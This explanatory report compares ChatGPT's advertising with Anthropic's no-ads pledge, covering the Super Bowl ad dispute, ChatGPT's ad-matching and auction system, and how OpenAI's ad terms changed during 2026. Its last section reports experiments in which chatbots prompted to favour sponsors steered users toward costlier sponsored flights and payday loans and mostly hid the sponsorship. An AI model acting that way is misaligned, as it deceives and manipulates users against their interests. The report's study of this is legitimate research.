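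The evidence that ads can pay for free use is stronger. OpenAI's run rate of $1 billion in August is about $1 a year for each weekly user. At Luna's list prices, a dollar buys about 1,250 exchanges of 1,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, or three to four a day. PPC Land reported 2.5 billion messages a day and 700 million weekly users for July 2025, which is also three to four messages a day per user. Ads at August's pace could therefore roughly cover the average user's plain-text use a year earlier. The estimate leaves out images, files, web searches and long conversations, which all cost more, and people have probably sent more messages since the limits went away. But OpenAI's own costs may be well below its list prices, and its ad revenue has grown since August.

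User numbers so far provide little evidence that ads brought in people who would otherwise have gone without ChatGPT. Its weekly users rose from 700 million in July 2025 to nearly 900 million in January 2026, before the first ad, and passed 1 billion by August. Growth was at least as fast before the ads as after them, although unlimited chats arrived too late to affect the August figure much.

Most plausibly, the cheaper model made unlimited text affordable and ad income makes it easier to keep offering. That supports OpenAI's modest claim, that ads help maintain free access, better than its claim that they reduce usage limits. Only the company's internal accounts could show what it would have done without ads.

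### Anthropic's way of widening access

Anthropic instead uses money from paying customers to fund a free service and programs for particular groups. Its investment in smaller models matters most for the general public, because a smaller model costs less to run, so the same subsidy can serve more people or give each of them more messages. OpenAI's August change shows how much this can achieve, and the method doesn't require ads.

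Anthropic's discounts for nonprofits help organisations that already want Claude and can pay something for it. Its training for teachers may be more useful than a higher message limit to a teacher who has never used a chatbot and doesn't know when to distrust one. But both programs reach people through institutions, so people outside those institutions still depend on the free plan. Anthropic's count of countries in the teacher training also doesn't show how many people took part or kept using Claude afterwards.

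Lower prices in poorer regions could reach more individuals. Anthropic has said it may consider them, and OpenAI has already offered them without ads. It launched ChatGPT Go in India and had expanded it to 171 countries by January 2026, before ChatGPT showed any advertising. But OpenAI was losing money at the time, so this too was a subsidy.

Ads may also help least in the countries where people can least afford a subscription. The Information notes that most of the world's advertising money comes from the United States. An extra user in a poor country will therefore usually earn OpenAI much less than an extra American, and free access there will still need a subsidy. OpenAI can get some of that subsidy from advertisers in rich countries, while Anthropic must get it from customers or investors.

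OpenAI's free plan reaches far more people than the access programs Anthropic has described. More than 1 billion people use ChatGPT each week, and even a small improvement to the free plan's limits affects a very large number of them. But OpenAI had much of this lead before it introduced ads, so the difference in reach doesn't measure what advertising achieved.

The two business models now create different incentives. Anthropic earns nothing from an additional free user unless that person, or perhaps their employer, later pays, so it has a reason to keep its free limits fairly tight. OpenAI can earn revenue immediately from an additional free user in a country with ads, so it has a reason to make its free plan generous. Ads also give OpenAI a reason to keep people in ChatGPT longer, a goal that its long-term value principle rules out.

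## What did the Super Bowl dispute add?

Anthropic released its pledge and a set of television commercials on 4 February. The commercials leave out the pledge's concessions to advertising. OpenAI's executives responded angrily, days before OpenAI began showing ads.

### The four films

The advertising agency Mother and the director Jeff Low made four films for the campaign, "A Time and a Place". Each opens with one word on screen: "Betrayal", "Deception", "Treachery" or "Violation". Someone then asks a chatbot, played by a human actor, for personal advice and gets a product pitch, as Ars Technica's *OpenAI is hoppin' mad about Anthropic's new Super Bowl TV ads* (2026) describes.

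Anthropic bought Super Bowl airtime for two of the films. The longer one, a minute long, ran shortly before kickoff. In it, a man on a therapist's couch asks how to communicate better with his mother. The therapist gives some bland advice, then suggests that if the relationship can't be fixed, he could meet "other older women" on a dating site called Golden Encounters. *Anthropic president talks debut Super Bowl ad, future of AI* (Dunn and McCarthy, 2026) gives the dialogue.

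The other film, half as long, ran in the first quarter. A man doing pull-ups asks how to get a six-pack quickly. His trainer asks for personal details, as if to write a workout plan, and then recommends insoles to make him taller, with a discount code. The scene illustrates a concern Anthropic raised in the pledge about how much people tell a chatbot.

Anthropic didn't disclose what it paid. The broadcaster NBC charged an average of $8 million for 30 seconds during the game, according to Fortune (2026).

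The films that Anthropic put online ended with "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." As *Anthropic's Super Bowl ad has a change* (2026) pointed out, the version broadcast during the game instead ended by saying that there is "a time and place for ads" but that conversations with AI "should not be one of them". The change replaced a prediction about Anthropic's rivals with an opinion that names nobody.

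It isn't clear whether Anthropic changed the line because of OpenAI's complaints. Marketing Brew's *About that AI Bowl* (2026) reports that Anthropic had always planned the change, so that one ad would build on the other. The campaign's title supports this, since it already contained the idea of the new line. But on 4 February SiliconANGLE (2026) had reported that both broadcast films would use the original wording.

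### How OpenAI replied

Altman replied the same day in a post of more than 400 words on X, which Tom's Guide's *'So clearly dishonest'* (2026) reprints in full. He wrote that the films were funny but "clearly dishonest", because OpenAI's most important principle for ads ruled out exactly what they showed. He also wrote that Anthropic sold "an expensive product to rich people" and wanted to control what others did with AI. As examples, he said it blocked some companies, including OpenAI, from its coding product and now wanted to tell competitors what their business models could be.

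Other OpenAI executives made similar points. Kate Rouch, the chief marketing officer, wrote on X: "Real betrayal isn't ads. It's control." She told Marketing Brew that the commercials were effective and funny but "untrue". *OpenAI vs. Anthropic Super Bowl ad clash* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, shared an employee's complaint that Anthropic's ads took a negative view of AI, and added that the two companies had fundamentally different outlooks.

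Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, said on *Good Morning America* that the commercial wasn't meant to be about any company other than Anthropic. That is hard to believe, because OpenAI had announced its ads less than three weeks earlier, and PPC Land reported that people in the industry quickly noticed that the six-pack film resembled a recent OpenAI commercial with a similar fitness scene.

OpenAI's executives made several complaints, and one could be right while the others were wrong. For example, a company that serves only rich people can still make honest commercials. The complaint about control has little to do with ads, since criticizing a competitor's business model on television doesn't stop the competitor from using it.

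### Were the films dishonest?

The films are wrong about where ChatGPT's ads appear. In the films, the adviser delivers the pitch as part of the advice, but OpenAI had promised labeled ads below the answer. When its test began the day after the game, someone who asked for recipe ideas might see an ad for a grocery delivery service below the answer, according to Axios' *OpenAI tests ads in ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI had also said it would keep ads out of chats about sensitive topics such as mental health, so the man on the therapist's couch might have seen no ad if OpenAI's software recognized the topic.

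The films are closer to the truth on targeting. OpenAI had said it would match ads to the current conversation, so a real user who asked about exercise could plausibly see an ad for sports equipment. But the jokes depend on an adviser who starts selling a product mid-sentence.

The best defense of the films is that they show where the incentives lead, whatever OpenAI promised at the start. Some evidence supports this. According to PPC Land, The Information reported in December 2025 that OpenAI employees had considered several ad designs, including one in which ChatGPT would give sponsored information preference in its answers. Anthropic's writers therefore didn't invent the idea, though OpenAI rejected that design in its published principles.

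Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who left OpenAI over its ads, makes a more careful case than the films do. According to The Decoder, she expected the first ads to follow the company's principles but worried about later versions, because the company was building a business with "strong incentives to override its own rules". In a separate commentary, The Decoder cited Altman's 2023 warning that AI would become superhumanly persuasive well before it matched humans in general intelligence, and concluded that the films looked more like a warning than satire.

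Some critics have found weaker evidence that ads could move into ChatGPT's answers. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights saw a hint of this in Fidji Simo's January statement that chatbots let people "go beyond static messages and links". But in OpenAI's Santa Fe example, the ad that users could ask about was separate from the answer, unlike the pitches in the films.

The best objection to the films is that many viewers would take them as a description of ChatGPT. A 30-second commercial has no room for OpenAI's principles, and "Ads are coming to AI" sounds like news. Viewers also couldn't compare the films with the real thing, because ChatGPT's ads hadn't started. Even Ars Technica wrote on 5 February that OpenAI had begun testing ads weeks earlier, while Altman said in an interview that day that the test hadn't begun. (The line was also a little late as news. Microsoft's Copilot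 chatbot already carried ads, as Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* (2026) points out.)

It is hard to say how many people the films misled. The analytics firm PeakMetrics, which studied posts on X, thought Anthropic's commercial may have reached fewer people than OpenAI's because viewers had to know about OpenAI's plans to get the joke. Viewers who didn't might not have thought of ChatGPT at all. But PeakMetrics measured mentions and sentiment, which don't show what people believed about the ads.

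On balance, the films with the original line were misleading about ChatGPT as it was in February 2026. "Dishonest" seems too strong for a sketch about a dating site for "cubs" and "cougars", since few viewers would think a real chatbot talked like that. But they could still come away thinking that ChatGPT would slip paid recommendations into its advice, which OpenAI had promised not to do. The broadcast line was fairer because it argued against ads in general without predicting what a competitor would do.

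The argument also led Altman to restate OpenAI's promise in stronger terms. He wrote that OpenAI "would obviously never run ads in the way Anthropic depicts them". The next day, he told the technology show TBPN that if it did, people would "rightfully" stop using the product, PPC Land reported. Unlike Anthropic's pledge, these remarks leave no room for a change of policy. A breach would be easy to spot if it looked like the sales pitches in the films. A subtle bias in ordinary recommendations would be much harder to notice, and Altman's phrase "exactly this" doesn't clearly cover it.

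### Does Claude serve only people who can pay?

Altman's remark about rich people is an unfair description of Claude's prices. Anthropic has a free plan, and in February its cheapest paid plan cost €15 a month when billed annually, according to PPC Land. That is about the same as ChatGPT Plus. OpenAI also had a much cheaper subscription, Go, and Anthropic had no equivalent. The remark is a fairer description of Anthropic's business, which depends mainly on companies that pay for Claude.

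The films leave out what people get in return for seeing ads. The Next Web's *Anthropic spent millions on Super Bowl ads to roast OpenAI* calls the campaign "advertising dressed up as principle" and argues that ads in chatbots are a matter of economics, since people who dislike them can pay to avoid them. That conclusion is too hasty, because a hidden sales motive in personal advice would be an ethical problem no matter who paid for the service. But it is a reasonable complaint about commercials that show only the drawbacks of ads.

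To show how different the two companies' situations were, Altman claimed that more people in Texas used ChatGPT for free than used Claude in the whole United States. He didn't give numbers or say how often someone had to use a chatbot to count as a user. Two surveys allow a rough check of his claim.

The Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) reports that 44% of American adults surveyed on 17–23 February said they had ever used ChatGPT, and 6% said they had ever used Claude. The country has roughly 270 million adults, about 24 million of them in Texas. If Texans are typical, about 10.6 million of them had used ChatGPT, including those who paid, compared with about 16 million Claude users nationwide, so Altman was wrong by this measure.

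Altman's claim is more plausible if only regular users count. In a survey from 3–5 March, Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos found that 3.0% of American adults, or about 8 million people, had used Claude in the past week (90% confidence interval 2.4% to 3.6%). For Altman's claim to hold, roughly three quarters of the Texans who ever use ChatGPT would have to use it every week without paying, which seems high but not impossible. Claude also probably had fewer users when Altman wrote, before the game. And these surveys don't count ChatGPT's teenage users, while Anthropic doesn't allow anyone under 18 to use Claude.

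So the claim is doubtful, but it could be true of weekly users. The broader point, that OpenAI has far more people to serve, is much better supported, since about seven times as many American adults used ChatGPT as used Claude.

### Did the campaign bring Claude more users?

Claude's use rose after the game. The French bank BNP Paribas analyzed visits and daily users, and Slashdot's *Anthropic's Claude Got 11% User Boost from Super Bowl Ad* summarizes CNBC's report of the results. ContentGrip's *Claude's no-ads message goes viral after Super Bowl jab at ChatGPT* reports the shorter of two comparisons by Appfigures, a firm that estimates app downloads. Appfigures' *Claude's Super Bowl Bet Paid Off* (2026) gives the longer one.

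| Measure | Period | Change for Claude | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to the site | After the game | +6.5% | Slashdot |
| Daily users | After the game | +11% | Slashdot |
| Daily downloads | 8–10 February, against the three days before | +32% (37,400 to 49,200) | ContentGrip |
| Downloads | 8–14 February, against 12–18 January | +211% | Appfigures |

The two download figures differ so much mainly because they have different baselines. The films had been online since 4 February, so downloads in the three days before the game already included some of the campaign's effect, and the 32% rise from those days probably understates it. The 211% covers nearly a month, in which Anthropic also released a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, so it probably includes some growth that had other causes.

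Competitors' figures make a general surge of interest in AI a less likely explanation. Over Appfigures' longer period, downloads fell by 2% for ChatGPT, 12% for Gemini and 15% for Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. BNP Paribas found that daily users rose by 2.7% for ChatGPT and 1.4% for Gemini after the game, although OpenAI and Google had advertised too. But these figures don't separate the effect of Anthropic's commercials from the effects of the new model, the news coverage or Altman's long reply, which gave the commercials more publicity.

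Appfigures concludes that the promise of no ads appealed to consumers. That is possible, but a funny commercial can also attract people who had never heard of Claude, and download counts don't show which reason led people to install the app.

Large percentages are also easier to reach from a small base. If ChatGPT had about seven times as many daily users as Claude, as the Pew figures suggest, its 2.7% gain was nearly twice as many people as Claude's 11%. And Claude's extra downloads in the first three days came to only about 35,000. At the average price of a 30-second slot, that is more than $225 for each one, before the cost of making the film or the slot before kickoff. (This leaves out later downloads, people who used the website, and any business customers the campaign attracted, who may be worth far more to Anthropic than someone trying a free app.)

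Claude grew much more over the following months, but that growth is harder to connect to the Super Bowl. Epoch AI found that weekly use of Claude among American adults rose from 3.0% in early March to 4.4% in mid-March, and was 4.3% in early April. It warned that it couldn't use the survey to attribute the rise to any particular event. The Decoder's *ChatGPT bleeds market share as Claude posts explosive monthly growth* later reported that Claude's share of visits to AI chatbots had risen from 2.2% to 6.02% in a single month.

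By then there was another likely cause. OpenAI had made a deal with the Pentagon while Anthropic was in a public dispute with it, according to *For the First Time, ChatGPT Reportedly Has Less Than Half* (Pearl, 2026). The article also reports that ChatGPT's share of the market for AI assistants had fallen to 46.4% by the end of May. Google accounts for much of that loss. According to The Decoder, Gemini's share of chatbot visits rose from 6% to about 25% over a year, a far larger gain than Claude's. The likely reason was Google's promotion of Gemini on Android phones.

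## How do ChatGPT's ads work, and what has changed since launch?

ChatGPT uses separate software to answer questions and to advertise products, unlike the adviser in Anthropic's films, who does both. OpenAI described the advertising software on its *Engineering* page on 21 October, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) summarizes the account. OpenAI is describing its own system, and outsiders can check only parts of the description.

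### From a prompt to an ad

Suppose someone on the free plan asks for a vegetarian Mexican dinner for six that takes less than an hour. While ChatGPT's main model writes the recipes, the ad system looks for an ad to show below them.

It starts with a search. Software turns the conversation into queries, which might include "Mexican meal kit", and into embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A toy version could have just two numbers, one for food and one for travel. The chat might be (0.9, 0.1), an ad for a grocery service (0.8, 0.2) and an ad for a hotel (0.1, 0.9). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives 0.74 for the chat and the grocery ad, but only 0.18 for the chat and the hotel ad. The grocery ad is therefore the closer match. (Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands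 of numbers, and most of them have no such neat meaning.)

Tens of thousands of businesses advertise in ChatGPT, so comparing every chat with every ad would be slow. The system instead uses an approximate index. In effect, it groups similar ads and searches only the most promising groups, which is faster but may occasionally miss the best match.

A language model that OpenAI trained further for this job then interprets the chat and nominates ads. This should catch details that a similarity score misses. For example, if the user adds "I've already done the shopping", a grocery ad would still score as very similar to the chat, even though it is now nearly useless.

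Businesses can guide the matching by writing "context hints", which describe the conversations or topics where their product may be relevant. OpenAI tells advertisers that these hints are not exact-match keywords and don't guarantee that an ad will appear in any particular conversation. In search advertising, by contrast, a business can usually bid on a phrase such as "enchilada kit".

Other checks remove ads that break OpenAI's policies, fall outside the advertiser's targeting, exceed its budget or duplicate another ad. The system also assesses how relevant each remaining ad is and how likely people are to engage with it.

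An auction, not the language model, then picks the winner and sets the price. OpenAI calls it a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction". In the textbook version, software multiplies each bid by a relevance score, and the winner pays just enough to stay ahead of the runner-up. With invented numbers, it might look like this:

| Ad | Bid per click | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grocery delivery | $4 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
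| Kitchen knives | $5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Credit card | $10 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

The grocery service wins and pays about $3.13 for a click, the price at which its score would equal the knife maker's. The credit card company comes last despite making the highest bid. Bids still affect the result, though, because the knife maker would win if it bid more than $6.40. OpenAI's actual formula may well be more complicated.

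A last check can drop the winning ad if it seems inappropriate or arrives too late. Otherwise, one labeled ad appears below the recipes, with the advertiser's name and logo, a headline, a short description and an image. According to EconoTimes, another model writes a neutral introduction for the ad.

ChatGPT's ads can be poorly matched to the topics they appear with. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* (2026) reported in August that the ads drew clicks at a reasonable rate, but the problem came after the click. OpenAI may have improved the matching since then.

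### What the separation prevents

The ad system has its own services, models and code, so an ad outage doesn't delay ChatGPT's answer and the result of the ad auction doesn't influence it. By default, according to OpenAI, ChatGPT can't see the ad, so someone who asks "Is that meal kit any good?" may have to explain which kit they mean.

In *Technical breakdown of OpenAI's ChatGPT advertising platform and attribution system*, Buchodi examined traffic from phones whose owners had agreed to take part and found that ads arrived in the same data stream as ChatGPT's response. This is consistent with OpenAI's account, since separate systems can write the ad and the response and send them together. But it can't confirm that account, because phone traffic doesn't show what happened in the data centre.

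The separation is also one-way, because ChatGPT's answers can affect which ads appear. The ad system processes the conversation, which can include ChatGPT's personalized replies when personalization is on. If ChatGPT suggests a slow cooker recipe, an ad for slow cookers may follow. A business can therefore profit from an answer it didn't influence. In principle, this gives OpenAI a reason to favor answers that mention things to buy, even though advertisers can't request them.

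A user can share an ad with the model that answers questions by selecting "Ask ChatGPT" in the ad's menu. Later chats may refer to that conversation if the user has that setting on. OpenAI promises that advertisers don't influence what ChatGPT says about a shared ad. But the model now has to assess material the advertiser wrote, and the user depends on its judgment because the ad is no longer kept separate from the model.

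OpenAI is also testing Sponsored Agents, which it introduced in September in *Reimagining advertising with AI*. People who click an ad can chat with an agent sponsored by the business. The agent's sales motive is at least open, like a shop assistant's. According to the help page, advertisers see the messages people send them through an ad but not those people's other chats.

### The same chat with personalization on and off

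Every ChatGPT ad can be based on the current conversation and the user's general location and language. An ad chosen from the conversation alone is a contextual ad. A personalized ad can also be based on past chats, ChatGPT's memory and the user's reactions to earlier ads.

Suppose the person planning the Mexican dinner told ChatGPT last month that their new flat had no oven, and last week hid two ads for meal kits. With personalization off, the ad system can use only the conversation about the dinner, and might choose an enchilada kit that needs baking. If personalization is on, it could instead choose a grocery service that delivers tortillas and beans. The second ad is probably more useful, but it uses a remark about the flat that the person made for an unrelated purpose.

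Users can also leave personalization on but turn off "Past chats and memory". The system can still learn from the hidden ads, but not from the remark about the oven. Deleting ads data stops OpenAI from using it for ads, though it may stay on the company's servers for up to 30 days. Viewing, clicking or hiding an ad doesn't add anything to ChatGPT's memory.

OpenAI keeps ads away from conversations about sensitive topics such as personal health, but that rule covers only where ads appear. The help page leaves open whether a memory from a health conversation could help select an ad shown next to a recipe a week later.

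OpenAI launched ads without personalization in Switzerland and the European Economic Area (the European Union plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Ads there are based on the current chat, which shows that ChatGPT can run ads without using past chats. The help page gives no reason for the lack of personalization, but a likely one is European privacy law, which limits how companies may use personal data for advertising. OpenAI describes personalized ads as "not initially available" in these countries, so it could introduce them later.

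### What advertisers learn, and what OpenAI learns

Advertisers can see what they spent, how often their ads appeared, how many clicks the ads received and how many conversions followed, such as purchases or sign-ups. OpenAI says it never gives advertisers a user's chats, memories, name, email address, precise location or IP address.

Many advertisers are pressing OpenAI for reports that would connect ads with the prompts that triggered them, according to EMARKETER's *ChatGPT advertisers push for prompt-level reporting and stronger placement insights*. Asad Awan, OpenAI's head of monetization, told aiadeconomy in May that OpenAI has to match the ads itself because it doesn't give advertisers the conversation (*OpenAI is Opening the Window on Its Ad Ambitions*). This restriction protects users, but it also means advertisers must largely trust OpenAI about why their ads appeared where they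 did.

OpenAI needs information from the advertiser's website to count conversions, and it offers two main tools for collecting it. The OpenAI Pixel is a small piece of code on the website that reports what visitors do. With the Conversions API, the advertiser's servers send the reports, which can include sales that the Pixel might miss.

In the dinner example, the process would look roughly like this:

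1. The user clicks the grocery ad, and the link carries a code that identifies the click.
2. The shop's website keeps the code while the user fills a cart.
3. When the user pays, the Pixel or the shop's computers report the sale to OpenAI.
4. OpenAI matches the sale to the ad and adds it to the shop's totals.

Buchodi's analysis supports the general picture. It found that each ad contains four encrypted tokens that link the click to later activity, and that tracking code on merchants' sites reports when someone views a product. OpenAI can therefore learn some of what people do after they leave ChatGPT, even if they don't buy anything.

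OpenAI wrote in May that better measurement also helps it show more relevant ads. Advertisers can now ask the system to aim for conversions instead of views or clicks. If most people who buy the enchilada kit came from chats about dinner parties, the system can favor similar chats. (Counting a sale after a click doesn't prove that the ad caused it, since some customers would have bought the kit anyway. OpenAI is working with measurement companies on experiments that compare regions, according to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026).)

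Advertisers may also use their own customer data. OpenAI's June terms described tools for uploading it, and by the end of August the company listed "custom audiences" among the platform's features. In online advertising, this usually means that a business supplies a list of customers and the platform finds their accounts. A grocery service could then aim ads at people who had stopped ordering. OpenAI had promised "guardrails to prevent narrow ads targeting" in February, and customer lists make those guardrails more important.

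OpenAI's explanation for users does not fully reflect these changes. In late October, the help page still described the reports to advertisers as aggregated figures "such as views and clicks" and said that OpenAI might explore other measurements over time, although the guide for advertisers already listed conversions. The user page's list of signals that help choose ads includes chats, memory and reactions to ads, but not customer lists or purchases on other websites. Elsewhere, the page mentions advertisers' "targeting selections" without explaining them.

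Advertisers can also infer what users were discussing with ChatGPT. A shop whose context hint is "vegetarian dinner parties" can guess that a visitor from that ad was discussing something similar, and if the visitor buys something, the shop also learns their name and address. The guess may be wrong, because hints don't determine exactly where ads appear. OpenAI hasn't broken its privacy promise in this case, because it hasn't shared the chat, but the advertiser may still learn something about the conversation.

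### Who and what OpenAI excludes

OpenAI doesn't show ads on plans above Go or in accounts that it identifies as belonging to someone under 18. If a user's stated age is missing or doubtful, software can estimate it from the age of the account, the usual times of use, usage patterns and the general topics discussed. These estimates will sometimes be wrong, so a teenager who uses ChatGPT mostly at night to ask adult-sounding questions might see ads, while an adult who asks about school algebra might not.

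OpenAI keeps all ads out of chats about personal health, mental health and politics, and it bans political ads everywhere in ChatGPT. A pharmacy that meets OpenAI's criteria may advertise in a suitable chat, but not in one about the user's own illness.

It is harder to judge which ads are appropriate when a chat only touches on a sensitive topic. If the user asking for a Mexican dinner adds that one guest has just had a heart attack, the chat is still mostly about recipes, but an ad for blood pressure tablets would be disturbing. In January, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights asked how a language model could reliably recognise sensitive topics among billions of personal questions. So far, OpenAI has responded with automated safeguards. According to its *Ad policies* (2026), updated on 20 November, these consider the context of a conversation as well as its content.

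These policies distinguish conversations that could embarrass an advertiser from those that are sensitive for the user. An ad beside a violent story could hurt a toy company's reputation even if the story isn't personal to the user. A calm question about divorce could be personal without embarrassing an advertiser. Advertisers have a commercial reason to check for conversations that could embarrass them, and some can use "Negative Phrases" to keep their ads away from particular subjects.

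In October, OpenAI announced pilots with DoubleVerify and Integral Ad Science, two outside companies that check where ads appear. Integral Ad Science said it would test the safeguards across a range of scenarios without compromising the privacy of real conversations. These tests could reveal obvious failures, but both companies mainly serve advertisers, so they may be better at finding an airline ad beside a story about a plane crash than an ill-judged ad beside a patient's worried question.

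### The terms early and late in 2026

The next table compares OpenAI's January and February announcements with its terms and products from October on.

| Term | January–February | October–December | Type of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | United States | 89 countries | Planned growth |
| Placement | Below answers | Also during image generation, in a US test | Planned growth |
| Data for choosing ads | January: current chat; February: also past chats and reactions to ads | Also custom audiences; no personalized ads at first in the EEA or Switzerland | Wider use of data |
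| Ranking | Most relevant ad first | Relevance and bids | Weaker wording |
| Logged-out users | No ads | Ads suitable for all audiences | Limit relaxed |
| Regulated subjects | No ads near "sensitive or regulated topics" | Some health and financial advertisers allowed; no ads near personal health chats | Limit relaxed |
| Measurement | Totals such as views and clicks | Also purchases and other conversions, in totals | Expanded |
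| Buying | Through OpenAI's sales staff, agencies and partners | Also self-service and outside software | Planned growth |
| Plans above Go | No ads | No ads | None |
| Advertisers' access to chats | None | None | None |

Much of the growth was in where and how businesses could buy ads. After the United States, ads expanded to Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and five more countries, including Britain and Japan, had them by 11 August. Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) reported in May that American businesses could start buying ads directly. Businesses in India, Europe, the Middle East and North Africa could do so from the end of August. The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* later reported that advertisers were using Magnite's and PubMatic's software to set budgets, place bids and upload ads.

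The ads below ChatGPT's answers became more elaborate. Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Multi-Advertiser Placements & Ads Manager Updates* (2026) reported a test in June that put several advertisers in one placement. By August, one ad could contain a row of products, according to Digiday's *OpenAI brings product carousels to ChatGPT ads*. In October, MediaPost's *OpenAI Unveils New, Autonomous Ad Enhancements* (2026) described a feature that lets OpenAI change an advertiser's headline, resize the ad's images, translate its text or adjust its link.

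The most visible change is the ad that appears while ChatGPT makes an image. OpenAI announced it on 5 October in *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026). Schoon's *ChatGPT is adding new ads* (2026) described it as bringing advertising to the processing time between prompts. The ad is labelled, can contain several pictures from one business, and disappears when the user's image is ready. The multi-image format became available to advertisers as an open beta on 26 October, according to OpenAI's *Creating ads for ChatGPT Ads*.

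An ad below an answer is easy to ignore because the user already has what they wanted. An ad shown during image generation is harder to ignore because the user is waiting and has little else to look at. This format also gives OpenAI some incentive to generate images slowly, since a longer wait keeps the ad on screen longer. There is no evidence that OpenAI does this, and delays would frustrate impatient users.

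### Does this confirm Anthropic's prediction?

Anthropic predicted that ads would appear in more places, become more effective and blur boundaries. In less than a year, ChatGPT's ads have come to fit the first two predictions well.

But those parts are a weak test, because almost any successful advertising business would have grown in similar ways. Selling ads in 89 countries also doesn't break a promise, since OpenAI had said it hoped to expand. In January it described its first placement as a starting point, and in February it said it would add "additional formats, objectives and buying models".

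OpenAI first changed its limits on the data used to choose ads before any ads had run. In January, it planned to choose ads "based on your current conversation". When the test began 24 days later, it also used past chats and reactions to ads. The January post did mention that users could turn off personalization, so the change was not a complete surprise, but someone who read only the description of the first test would have expected OpenAI to use less of their data.

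OpenAI also changed its wording on ranking. In February, it said that if several advertisers qualified, it would first show the ad "most relevant to your chat". By October, it was considering bids as well. The two rules can choose different ads. In the earlier auction example, the knife maker could beat the more relevant grocery service under the October rule by bidding enough. The February text may have been only a rough description, since one would expect an ad business to consider price eventually.

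The rules for sensitive and regulated subjects weakened more clearly. The early announcements excluded ads near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". In October the exclusion covered "sensitive topics, including personal health, mental health, or politics", which dropped "regulated" and narrowed "health" to "personal health". Read literally, the newer version could allow an ad beside a general question about how vaccines work. OpenAI also allowed some health and financial companies to advertise. AdExchanger's *Healthcare Ads Are Coming To ChatGPT* had signaled this change by mid-May.

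Ads for logged-out users weaken the protection for teenagers. OpenAI still promises not to show ads to accounts it identifies as belonging to minors, but that promise doesn't cover a 15-year-old who uses ChatGPT without logging in. OpenAI responds by restricting logged-out ads to those suitable for all audiences and keeping ads with mature content for eligible logged-in users. This reduces the harm from unsuitable ads, but logged-out teenagers can still see advertising.

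None of these changes clearly breaks an earlier commitment. OpenAI had presented the limits on sensitive topics as terms of its test, and said in February that it would expand as its safeguards improved. It is fair to say that OpenAI has weakened its rules on regulated subjects and logged-out users. Adding conversions to advertisers' reports is closer to ordinary growth, because OpenAI had promised aggregate figures and the figures are still aggregate.

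The central promises stayed the same. OpenAI still labels its ads, keeps them outside the answer and withholds conversations from advertisers. Plans above Go still have no ads, and users can still turn off personalization. Anthropic was right that the ads would spread and that some limits on them would loosen. OpenAI's published terms don't support the more serious fear, that advertisers would gain influence over the answers, but terms alone can't rule it out.

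## Do ads change a chatbot's advice or users' trust?

Several experiments in 2026 found that a chatbot instructed to promote sponsors can change what people choose, usually without their noticing. ChatGPT's ads work differently, because separate software selects them and shows them below the answer. Nobody seems to have published a study of whether these ads affect ChatGPT's advice. OpenAI says the ads haven't reduced users' trust, but it has released no figures.

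### Three ways ads could influence advice

Ads could change a chatbot's advice most directly if an advertiser's message appeared in the answer, as in Anthropic's films. OpenAI rules this out under answer independence, promising that ads are always labeled and separate from the answer.

A company could also instruct or train the answering model to favor sponsors. Instructions usually go in a system prompt, which the company places before the conversation and users don't normally see. For training, *Advertising in AI systems* (2025) describes how a developer could show a model "golden" examples of well-placed ads and then use feedback as a reward. A model trained to favor sponsors might mention a brand slightly more often than it should, without writing anything that resembles an ad. Answer independence rules this out too, since OpenAI says that it optimizes answers for what is most helpful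 to the user.

Product decisions can also change the advice even if the ads stay separate from the answers. Suppose OpenAI tests two versions of ChatGPT, and one ends its recipes with a remark about cookware. People who get that version ask more about pans and click more ads, so managers release it to everyone. No advertiser asked for the change, and every ad is still labeled. A strict reader could say that ads had influenced the answers, but OpenAI's explanation of answer independence doesn't cover decisions like this. OpenAI's promise not to optimize for time spent addresses only part of the problem, because a chat can become more commercial without getting longer.

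Most of the research is about ads inside answers and models instructed to favor sponsors. Both are much easier to reproduce in an experiment than a company's product decisions.

### Models often do what the sponsor wants

In the broadest test of models, *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models the role of a travel assistant for a booking company that earned extra commission from certain airlines. The system prompt encouraged the model to favor those airlines but didn't require it. When a user asked for a flight, the model could choose between two, and the sponsored one cost nearly twice as much. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user, and chose the sponsors at random so that a model's bias for or against an airline wouldn't distort the results.

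Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude Opus 4.5.

Models also recommended the sponsored flight more often to users whose occupation suggested a high income (64%) than to those whose occupation suggested a low one (49%). In a follow-up, the researchers told the models how much money the user had and how much commission the company would earn. They then fitted a formula with three parts: the model's general tendency to recommend the sponsor, the extra cost as a share of the user's wealth, and the commission. An extra $700, for example, is 35% of the wealth of a user with $2,000 but 0.35% for a user with $200,000. Most models responded to the extra cost as a share of wealth, but less consistently to the size of the commission. So they seem to have been following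 a hint from the company more than calculating how to make it money.

When users asked to book a particular airline that wasn't a sponsor, GPT-5.1 brought up the sponsored alternative 88% of the time. The researchers found no false statements about prices or flight times, but models that mentioned a sponsored flight failed to disclose the sponsorship in 65% of cases on average. In another test, a user in financial trouble asked for advice, and the model was instructed in its system prompt to promote payday lenders, which make expensive short-term loans, if this was necessary for the user's benefit. Claude Opus 4.5 almost never promoted them, while the other models tested did so at least 60% of the time.

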